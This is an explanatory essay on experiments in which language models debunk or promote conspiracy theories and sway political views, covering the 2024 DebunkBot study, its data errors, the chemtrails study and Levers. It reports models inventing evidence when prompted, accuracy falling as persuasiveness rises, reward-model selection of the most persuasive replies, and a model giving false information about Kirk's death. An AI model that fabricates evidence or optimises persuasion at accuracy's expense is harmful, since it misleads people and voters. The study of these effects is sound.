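# What AI debunking and persuasion experiments imply for resisting AI arguments

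## The experiments and the question they raise

Since 2024, psychologists and political scientists have been testing whether a short text conversation with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what a person believes. The conversations have covered conspiracy theories, government policy, election candidates and everyday moral dilemmas. In most of these experiments people change their minds, and researchers disagree about whether that is good.

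Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. One participant chose "chemtrails", the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and put the chance that it was true at 49 out of 100. The researchers had instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for the theory, and it did so with made-up evidence. Over a few messages the participant went from vague concern to writing that "we need to stand up to people in power", and then rated the theory at 99. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims and explained that the trails are ordinary condensation. The participant then rated the theory at 10.

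Few participants moved that far. Belief rose by an average of 11.9 points among all those who heard this version of GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy theory. Still, in one sitting, that participant found a case for chemtrails and then a case against them close to conclusive, and the same model wrote both.

### How the experiments work

Nearly all the studies follow the same plan, which begins with participants giving a rating from 0 to 100. In the conspiracy studies, participants first describe a theory and their reasons for believing it in their own words, and a model condenses this into a single statement. Participants then rate their confidence that the statement is true, where 0 means "definitely false", 50 "uncertain" and 100 "definitely true". On political questions, the researchers write the statements. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with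 Conversational AI*, gave each of nearly 77,000 British adults an issue from a list of 707 and used a three-item scale to measure agreement.

A computer then assigns each participant at random to one of two or more groups. In the best-known study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), 60% of participants talked with the model about their conspiracy theory and 40% about something neutral. Random assignment means the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so if they differ afterwards, the conversation is the likely reason.

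The neutral conversation serves as the control. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), control participants discussed firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), they discussed travel. A control is needed because ratings can change without any persuasion. Someone who would usually answer 75 may answer 85 the first time and move back toward 75 the second time. This is called regression to the mean, and the conspiracy studies are prone to it because they keep only people whose first rating was 50 or higher. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory with the model and by 1.4 points among those who discussed the neutral topics, so about 13 points of the drop can be attributed to discussing the theory.

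The chemtrails study is an exception. It had no neutral arm, because control groups in earlier studies of the same kind had shown almost no change, and because its main aim was to compare arguing for a theory with arguing against it. Its figures are simple before-and-after differences.

What the model argues depends on its prompt, the written instructions it receives before the conversation starts. In the 2024 study, the researchers prompted it to "very effectively persuade" the participant to give up the theory, and included the participant's own reasons and first rating so that the model could answer those reasons. Hackenburg and Tappin's team fixed the stance in advance and added one of eight rhetorical strategies at random, such as telling stories or supplying many facts. Such a model is an assigned-side source, meaning that someone has told it which conclusion to reach before it has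 seen any argument. A few experiments constrain the model less. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the researchers told ChatGPT to defend whatever academic economists agree on and left it to work out what that was. Participants in *DeliberationBench* simply discussed a policy topic with a chatbot.

The conversations were short, typically three rounds of messages over about eight minutes in the 2024 study and an average of seven turns over nine minutes in the British political conversations. The studies differ more in what participants were told beforehand. Those in the 2024 study knew they were talking to an AI. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment on the 2024 US presidential race in which participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In *AI out-persuades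 expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders and did not tell participants which they were talking to. These differences matter to anyone who suspects that people are persuaded by the label "AI" and hardly notice the argument.

After the conversation, participants answer the original question again. Some researchers also contact them later, since a person may give way only temporarily, out of politeness or fatigue. The 2024 study followed up after ten days and again after two months, *Levers* after one month, and Hackenburg and Wagner's team after five to ten months. Some participants never reply, and those who do may be the ones the conversation impressed most. Researchers can check whether an effect remains if they assume that everyone who failed to reply had returned to their starting belief.

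The models tested in these experiments are older than the strongest models of December 2026. The 2024 study used GPT-4 Turbo, and much of the work that followed used GPT-4o, including the first three of the four chemtrails-style experiments. Studies published in 2026 added newer systems, among them GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.20. Each new generation is not necessarily more persuasive than the last. Hackenburg and colleagues found a 3.5-point gap in persuasiveness between two releases of GPT-4o that they treated as equal in size but that differed in their later training. That gap was larger than the gain they predicted from training a model with a hundred times the computing power.

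### Points and percentages

Researchers report these changes in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting level, and the two are easy to confuse. If a person's belief in a theory falls from 80 to 64, it has fallen by 16 percentage points, or 20% of its starting level. A fall from 40 to 24 is also 16 points, but it is 40% of the starting level.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between studies. In *Just the Facts*, belief dropped from 80.5 to 65.9, which is 14.6 points, or 18% of the starting level. In the first experiment of the chemtrails paper, where people began near the middle of the scale, the model's arguments against their theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, or 22%. The second drop looks larger as a percentage because belief started lower, but it was smaller in points. Points are the safer unit for comparing studies, but the widely repeated figure for the 2024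 study, a reduction of about 20%, is a percentage.

An average drop in points does not show how many people abandoned a belief. The average is the same whether ten people each drop 16 points or four drop 40 and six do not change. So in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues also counted how many participants crossed the midpoint. Of those who began above 50, 23.1% ended below it after discussing their theory with the model, against 1.5% in the control group. Most participants became less sure of their theory but still thought it more likely true than false.

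A point on a belief scale also differs from a percentage point of the vote. Vargiu and Nai write that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, which is a share of voters. Chatbots raised support for a presidential candidate by 2 to 3 points, but this is an average change on a 0 to 100 scale of preference, and some of it will have occurred among people whose vote was never in doubt.

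### Three answers to an argument one cannot refute

The participant who ended at 99 had faced an unrefuted argument, here meaning one in which the listener can find no flaw, whether or not it has one. Most people who use these systems will face such arguments, because a model can produce facts on almost any subject faster than anyone can check them. The practical question is whether you should change your mind when an AI gives you an argument you cannot answer.

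The experiments alone cannot settle what people ought to do, because they measure only what people do. People currently give three answers, each of which draws on the experiments or on ideas relevant to them.

One answer is that people should accept arguments backed by evidence, whatever their source. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Thomas Costello, the 2024 study's lead author, takes the results as "cause for optimism" about people's willingness to update when they see good arguments. If believers in a conspiracy theory had simply never seen good counterevidence, advising them to resist it would be perverse.

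Others want defences, because AI can also persuade people of false claims. The chemtrails study found that GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it, and *Levers* found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Proposals range from rules for companies that build models to help for listeners. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that people read before the conversation.

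The third answer is to give unrefuted arguments little or no weight in subjects where people can't tell good arguments from bad. Scott Alexander set this out in his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, after finding books of crank ancient history and their rebuttals equally convincing. He reasoned that if false arguments sound as good as true ones, then sounding good is no evidence of truth, and it is sensible to keep one's earlier beliefs.

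Some researchers have produced evidence for more than one of these answers, so the answers don't neatly divide the field into camps. Costello, Pennycook and Rand wrote the 2024 study that is the main evidence for the first answer, and they also helped write the chemtrails study, which is a main piece of evidence for the second.

The answers disagree about the chemtrails participant. A defender of the first can say that the move from 49 to 10 was right and the move from 49 to 99 was a mistake, since the evidence behind it was invented. The second side can reply that the participant had no way to tell the two apart at the time. Someone following Alexander would have stayed near 49 throughout or deferred to experts on the atmosphere. They would have ignored the fabricated evidence, but also the sound rebuttal, unless the experts' word was enough for them to accept it.

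### Deferring and weighing reasons

People can change their minds because of an AI by weighing the reasons it gives or by deferring to it, that is, believing something because a source says so. Both can produce the same change in a belief rating. Suppose two people both lower their belief in chemtrails from 80 to 64. The first followed an explanation of how water vapour in engine exhaust freezes in cold, humid air, and saw that it accounts for trails that linger on some days and vanish on others. The second didn't follow the explanation, but thinks that a system trained on so much text is probably right.

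Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, explain why the difference matters, above all in ethics. People who are convinced by a model's reasons may come to understand more, while people who defer to it may stop gaining understanding or even lose some. The difference also matters in practice, because someone who has grasped a reason can use it again and notice when a later argument contradicts it. Someone who defers depends on the source being reliable, and a model told which side to argue is reliable only if whoever wrote the prompt chose the right side.

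Experimenters can't tell from a rating which of the two took place, so they have to vary either the content or the speaker and hold the other constant. They can take the facts out of the model's messages and leave the speaker the same, or keep the arguments and change what participants are told about the speaker. *Just the Facts* includes both kinds of condition, to separate what it calls content-based explanations of persuasion from source-based ones.

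The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definition. A listener may follow every step of an argument and still take its premises on trust, such as the date of a document, the result of a study or the number of witnesses. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues point out that people cannot check such claims during a conversation. The participant who went to 99 may well have weighed reasons with some care, but those reasons rested on facts that GPT-4o had invented.

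## The case for letting AI arguments change minds

Psychologists have mostly explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it serves. Believing that a hidden group runs the world may give a person a sense of control or certainty, or the feeling of knowing something that others have missed. If a belief serves such a need, showing that it is false doesn't remove the need, so arguing with a believer should have little effect. Earlier experiments seemed to support this view. Costello and colleagues (2024) cite a pooled analysis of 273 results with an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations, though that work mostly concerned related problems, such as making people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general.

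Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that debunking often fails because it doesn't address each believer's specific reasons. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and two believers in the same theory may rely on quite different details, which a standard rebuttal may never mention. Few human debunkers know enough to do better, because nobody can study every theory. A language model has been trained on material about nearly all of them and can answer a particular person's reasons. The three researchers suggested that believers "simply have not been given good enough counterevidence". Pennycook told MIT Sloan that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", provided it relates to what people actually believe.

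### The 2024 study

In January 2024, Costello and colleagues recruited Americans for their first experiment through Connect, CloudResearch's pool of paid survey takers, with quotas that matched the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants rated 15 popular conspiracy theories, then described their own. About 72% of those who finished these questions held a belief that qualified for the study.

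GPT-4 Turbo had each participant's reasons from the start, so its first reply could address them. For example, someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 because of the way one building fell would read about that building. The model had no internet access and relied on its training. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Relative to its starting level, it fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group. Belief ended below the midpoint of the scale for 27.4% of treated participants and 2.4% of controls.

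Rating 15 theories beforehand might have led some participants to adopt a new one, which would be easy to give up. So the researchers removed that step in a second, larger experiment. They also blocked copying and pasting to stop participants from having a chatbot write their answers. Belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group, or 19% of the starting level, which was a smaller drop than in the first experiment. In a further test with survey respondents from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents tend to pay less attention, belief fell by 11 points.

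Belief fell even among the most committed believers, though by less than among others, contrary to the needs-based account's prediction that they wouldn't move. Among participants who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the model lowered belief by 5.8 points, but so few people gave that answer that the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11. Belief in politically charged theories fell about as much as belief in the rest, with drops of 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 for the Covid-19 pandemic.

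Costello and colleagues followed up the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return toward the original belief at either point. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but an effect of 12.7 points remained even when the researchers assumed that all of them had returned fully to their original belief. The researchers take the lasting effect as a sign that people had thought the arguments through, since psychologists generally find that changes produced by mood or superficial cues fade sooner.

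The conversations also affected beliefs that nobody had discussed. In the first experiment, average belief in the 15 popular theories fell by 3 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Most participants already doubted most of those theories, so their belief had little room to fall. Belief in the theories that participants had accepted at the outset fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group, and a gap of about 5 points remained two months later. In the second experiment, treated participants said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. The conversations did not produce a statistically significant reduction in their willingness to join a protest supporting it.

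This spillover is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view than it looks, because facts about the moon landing are not evidence about the death of Princess Diana. Participants might reasonably have concluded that they had been too quick to believe this sort of story, which would be a lesson drawn from the evidence. But they might equally have come away with a vague sense that conspiracy theories are embarrassing, and their ratings would look the same.

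The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to evaluate all 128 claims the model made in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true (99.2%), one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative slant in any. That is a small sample from thousands of messages, and checking claims individually can't detect paltering, which means misleading someone with a selection of true statements. Still, the result makes it unlikely that these participants gave up their theories because the model made things up.

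### Errors in the published data

The paper won the American Association for the Advancement of Science's Newcomb Cleveland Prize in February 2026. A few months later its authors learned of problems with their public dataset that made some of the published figures hard to reproduce. In June *Science* issued an expression of concern, a formal warning that a journal attaches to a paper while it investigates. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the paper's rules for excluding participants differed from those in the analysis code, and that a mistake in merging files had added rows that did not belong in the dataset.

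Both faults could matter. If researchers exclude people under one rule and describe another, the choice of rule may favour the result they hoped for, even when nobody intends it. The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Costello said the same in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, adding that he was grateful for the chance to correct the record.

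The corrected data appeared on 29 September 2026 in an update to the public archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The first experiment now has 748 participants after screening, down from 774. The two experiments together have 2,094, down from 2,190 in the original abstract. Of the current participants, 2,044 gave ratings both before and after the conversation. The analysis of protest intentions now uses only one of the second experiment's two survey waves. The revised abstract keeps every main conclusion: the conversations reduced belief by about 20%, the reduction persisted after two months, belief in other conspiracy theories also fell, and intended behaviour shifted. The 16.8-point and 12.3-point effects come from the original analysis, so their decimals are less reliable than the rounded figure.

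New experiments are better reassurance than any reanalysis, because a merging error in one dataset can't affect data from new participants. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who had no part in the original work, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand have also found effects of similar size in new samples, in experiments they designed to find out what causes the drop in belief. Nyhan also thinks journals should rerun authors' code on their data before publishing.

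### Taking out one ingredient at a time

A chatbot is polite, fluent and tireless, and it may seem neutral. Any of these traits, rather than the facts it presents, could change people's minds. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues altered one feature of the 2024 conversation at a time. They divided 1,290 participants among eight versions, or arms, all of which used GPT-4.

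| Arm | What the researchers changed | Participants | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: a close copy of the 2024 conversation | 333 | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The model informs and does not try to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model keeps its replies as short as it can | 137 | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
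| Adversarial | Participants are told that the exchange is a debate with the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The statement that participants rate leaves out their own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rate their belief before they set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The model tries to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

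Only the No Facts arm differed clearly from the baseline. When GPT-4 could not use evidence or reasoned argument, its effect fell by about two thirds, and 5.7% of participants crossed the midpoint, compared with 16.5% at baseline.

The Adversarial arm tests the popular advice that people change their minds only when they feel safe and unchallenged. Telling participants that they were in a debate should have put them on guard, but it made no detectable difference. Announcing the AI's purpose in advance also made no detectable difference, though it should have weakened the effect if people had been moved only because they thought the AI was neutral. In the Concise arm, the model wrote about half as many words as the baseline model and made roughly 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26, so volume alone does not explain the effect either.

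In the 2024 study, the statement that people rated often included their own evidence. Someone could therefore lower their rating because one piece of that evidence had turned out to be wrong, while believing in the plot as firmly as before. To test for this, the researchers kept the evidence out of the statement in the Abstracted Summary and Belief-First arms, and belief fell just as far.

With about 130 people in most arms, these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that each altered version except No Facts kept at least half of the effect. So a debate framing or a warning might still reduce the effect by a quarter without the experiment detecting it.

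The No Facts result has also changed since the 2025 preprint, in which Costello and colleagues reported, from 1,297 participants, that the model had no effect without counterevidence. In the revised version of November 2026, belief fell by a small but statistically reliable 3.8 points. The model in that arm still told people that their theory was false, so the drop gives some idea of how much an assertion without evidence can lower belief when combined with friendliness and good stories. Part of the drop is probably noise, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group.

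The No Facts instruction removed factual evidence, counterargument and logical reasoning together, and the model used anecdotes, metaphors and appeals to empathy instead. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of learning a new fact from that of being shown a flaw in an argument. This hardly matters for the optimistic view, since both are good reasons to change one's mind, but it makes the title *Just the Facts* a little too narrow for the finding.

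The second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Some participants read a single message that answered their stated reasons, with no chance to reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full dialogue. The researchers estimated that the single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Being listened to over several rounds may help somewhat, but a single reply tailored to people's reasons produced most of the change.

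Participants in the first experiment who felt persuaded mostly gave the same explanation, crediting the AI's evidence and reasoning. This is weak support, since most people would rather say that facts convinced them than that a friendly tone did.

One result in the second experiment fits poorly with the claim that believers had never met good counterevidence. Before the conversation, participants reported how many arguments against their theory they had heard and whether they had discussed it with people who disagreed. If lack of exposure were the problem, people who had heard little should have moved more, but they did not. Participants who had found earlier counterarguments weak moved somewhat less than others, although the claim seems to imply that they would move more once they heard a strong one. Costello, Pennycook and Rand can answer that people may hear many arguments without hearing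 a good one on the point that matters to them. That is plausible, but their questions did not measure it. People who call every counterargument weak may also simply be hard to persuade.

### Whether the speaker matters

Even if facts are necessary, people might believe them because a computer supplied them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o for two rounds, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". In half the conversations, the model also wrote in a more human style. About half the participants defended a conspiracy theory, and the others defended a belief that experts reject but that involves no plot, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

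Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in the other claims by 5. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference. (*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) gives the drop for conspiracy theories as 12 percentage points, apparently because Dolan mistook the paper's figure of 11.8% of the starting level for points.) Many participants in the expert group, but not all, took the AI for a human. When they later described their partner, 45% used words that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

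Nearly half of the people who began the study dropped out, with slightly more dropouts in the expert group, though the result held when the researchers assumed that no one who left had changed their mind. The study included no neutral conversation for comparison, so some of the 10 points may be ordinary drift in the ratings.

The larger problem is the choice of labels, because "expert" is about the most trustworthy description one could give a stranger. If people defer to experts and to AI systems about equally, the two groups will change their minds by the same amount even if nobody weighs the arguments. Boissin and colleagues did show that the AI label has no special power to persuade. Boissin told Dolan in an interview that source effects may exist elsewhere, and that her team plans to test an AI that participants have reason to distrust.

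Other researchers have found that the source does matter. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) put their conclusion in their title, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*. The AI label seems to have weakened the effect of the arguments without eliminating it. In the economics experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who had been led to see ChatGPT as politically biased changed their minds less and rated it as less persuasive.

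Trust in AI also predicts how much people's beliefs change. Costello and colleagues pooled the second *Just the Facts* experiment with both experiments from 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants who had rated their trust in AI systems on a seven-point scale. Belief fell about 2 points more for each extra point of trust. But it still fell by 10.7 points among people with well below average trust. If deference explained most of the effect, it should have been close to zero for people who don't trust AI.

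Together, these results suggest that people respond to both the speaker and the content, but more to the content. A reasonable listener would do the same, since a source's bias is a good reason to discount what it tells you.

### Beliefs tied to identity, and events with few facts

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test of AI debunking than chemtrails or UFOs. They are centuries old and tied to religious and ethnic hostility, so believers are protecting more than a mistaken opinion. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,224 participants and two control groups. Conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief in the theories, which suggests that prejudice does not make people unable to respond to evidence.

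Theories that are only days old pose a different difficulty, because no one has yet written the investigations and detailed rebuttals from which a model could learn. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another about a week after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants who believed there was more to the story talked with a version of Google's Gemini, read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event, or discussed cats and dogs.

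Talking with the model lowered belief by about 7 points relative to the cats-and-dogs group in both experiments. Reading the list had very little effect. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did in the Trump experiment and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. On some other questions, such as whether there had been a cover-up of the attempt on Trump, the conversation's advantage over the list was smaller and less certain.

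This complicates the claim that facts are what persuade people, because the list consisted entirely of facts. The single message in *Just the Facts* suggests one explanation. It succeeded without any dialogue, but it answered the reader's own reasons, which the list couldn't do. Facts may persuade people only when someone connects those facts to the reasons people already have, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand originally proposed. But none of these experiments compared identical facts with and without tailoring, so this is an inference across studies that also differ in other ways.

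The model's arguments also differed when little was known about an event. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives, a smaller share of the model's text was evidence and reasoning than in conversations about older theories, and a larger share was calls for caution, questions and recommendations of reliable sources. That nobody knows yet is still a relevant consideration for a person who feels sure of a plot three days after a shooting, and it is usually correct. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, however, the model gave participants the false information that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding those conversations did not change the immediate results in any important way.

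### People who came to argue

Participants in all these studies were paid to have the conversation. The researchers also opened a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone could chat with the AI. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined the data that visitors agreed to share. Of those who finished, 61% were less certain of their theory afterwards, 17% were more certain and 23% had not changed.

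There was no control group, and the visitors were very different from the general public. More of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma, and 68% leaned Democratic. About a third of visitors refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman regrets that the most suspicious people may be among them. The most common pattern was to start and end at 100, which 9% did. Another 6% started and ended at 0, so they never believed the theory they had typed in. Some visitors were surely joking. A majority still changed their ratings, even though, as Dollman points out, the site's name and its invitation to "test your beliefs against an AI" framed the visit as a contest won by not budging.

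Dollman's session shows a weakness of tailored replies. He argued that Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and for most of the conversation he found the model long-winded, and vague when he asked for specifics. He then asked for the single strongest piece of evidence against his view, and its answer was the most convincing thing it had written. A model that only responds to a person's stated reasons may never get to the best evidence. Visitors also mostly wrote fewer than 50 words a message, while the model wrote 400 or more, and many ended with just "thanks" or "bye". The transcripts are therefore poor evidence that people were reasoning hard, although someone can read closely and type little.

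Some conspiracy beliefs may also be easier to shift than the term "conspiracy theorist" implies. An independent academic quoted in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2024) mentioned a seven-month study of Australians and New Zealanders in which some participants drifted in and out of believing in conspiracies. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand say they have not tested people who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups, and they doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

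### From what moves people to what should

Defenders of the optimistic view infer that people who change their minds in these conversations have usually done something sensible. Participants moved a good deal when the model gave them relevant facts and reasons, but only a little when it gave them warmth and stories. Nearly all the model's factual claims in the 2024 study were true. We ordinarily call people reasonable when they change their minds on learning relevant truths, and it makes no difference that a machine found them.

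The size of the change fits this too. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the old odds by how much likelier the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, or from odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the theory to about 2 to 1. The typical believer therefore treated the whole conversation as roughly twice as likely if the theory was false as if it was true, although this is approximate because averages do not convert exactly into odds. A change of that size hardly suggests gullibility, and if the counterevidence is as strong as the researchers think, most participants gave it too little weight.

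The inference assumes that when a model's statements look like evidence, they usually are evidence, which experiments on persuasion can't establish. Participants who can't check the model's claims are reasonable to respond to them only if this assumption holds. The fact-check supports it for GPT-4 Turbo under instructions to debunk, but can't support it for a model with other instructions, such as the GPT-4o that argued for chemtrails.

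Costello, Pennycook and Rand raised that danger themselves in 2024 and called for guardrails on the models, but they did not advise people to stop listening. Someone whose belief falls from 80 to 66 after reading an accurate answer to their own reasons is closer to the truth, and would have stayed at 80 if they had ignored the AI.

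## The case for defences against AI persuasion

In the debunking experiments, researchers knew which way belief ought to move, but they can't know this for political questions, because people who disagree about immigration or taxes differ in their values as well as their factual beliefs. When a model moves people nine points on such a question, researchers can say only that they moved toward the position named in the prompt. Most of the case for defences comes from experiments on political questions, which show how far models can move people, who could build a persuasive model, and what happens to accuracy as models get better at persuading.

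### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest of these experiments is *Levers*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 19 models talk with 76,977 people and argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. In the average condition, a conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position.

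The researchers varied the model's size, its training, its prompt and the information it had about the participant. The most influence would go to the few companies that can afford the largest models if size mattered most, or to whoever holds the data if personal information did. Size and personal information both had fairly small effects. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1, even when the model was given the person's first rating, their reasons and nine further facts such as age and party.

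The comparison in *Levers* measures only what advance information about a participant adds to an ordinary conversation. A model without that information could still read and answer whatever the participant wrote, so the result need not conflict with the debunking experiments, where answering a believer's own reasons looked important.

Post-training, the training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, made more difference, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most successful method used a second model, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change minds. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the average effect of the openly available models by 2.3 points, from a starting point of 7.3. Training models to imitate the most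 persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing.

Using a reward model to choose its replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. The leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to make much difference. The small model's gain matters more for regulation, because a company can stop its own chatbot from running a covert campaign but has no control over a model on somebody's laptop.

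The prompt mattered too. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Techniques that psychologists have recommended for human persuaders did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

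Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed 26.1 points.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The fact-heavy prompt suggested an explanation, so the team counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure called claim density. Across the eight prompts, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the experiment's conditions.

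The researchers checked accuracy with a web-searching model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the figure was lower in many of the conditions where persuasion was higher. With the fact-heavy prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and 62% of its claims were accurate instead of 78%. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered accuracy less, by 2.2 percentage points in the openly available models.

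In the most persuasive settings, models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, they made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. That works out to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive settings, compared with about one in the average condition.

This doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary fact-heavy prompt. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole experiment, inaccurate claims also showed no extra persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods,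 can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing them runs short of accurate ones.

Making models more accurate doesn't always make them less persuasive. Training them to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims more accurate, by 4.9 percentage points, without reducing their persuasiveness. A company could in principle demand accuracy without giving up much influence, but the worry is that it would have little reason to. If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, a campaign that checks its facts spends time and money without gaining votes. Experiments that randomly assign models to argue for true or false claims test more directly whether the two are equally persuasive.

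### Voters and candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, examined the same concern in real elections and appeared in *Nature* in the same month as *Levers*. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points toward her after about six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points before the 2025 elections, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Vargiu and Nai note that a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts. Most Americans had made up their minds about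 Trump long before, but probably far fewer had a settled view on psychedelics.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, a measure closer to actual voting than a preference scale. Talking with the pro-Harris model raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump model raised Trump's share by 1.4. In Canada the increases were larger, at 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. The American models also made their own candidate's supporters between 2 and 3 points more likely to say that they would vote. People gave these answers just after the conversation, and the study did not track how they actually voted.

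In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some models to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the rise in support for Poilievre from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. For Carney and both Polish candidates, removing facts made no reliable difference to how people said they would vote. A yes-or-no measure of voting can miss moderate effects, but on this outcome the evidence that facts increase persuasion comes from one candidate out of four.

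Lin and colleagues also scored the conversations for 27 rhetorical strategies, and supplying facts was one of the best predictors of persuasion. A referee of an earlier draft, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, had objected in the journal's peer-review file that this kind of correlational evidence does not show which strategies cause persuasion.

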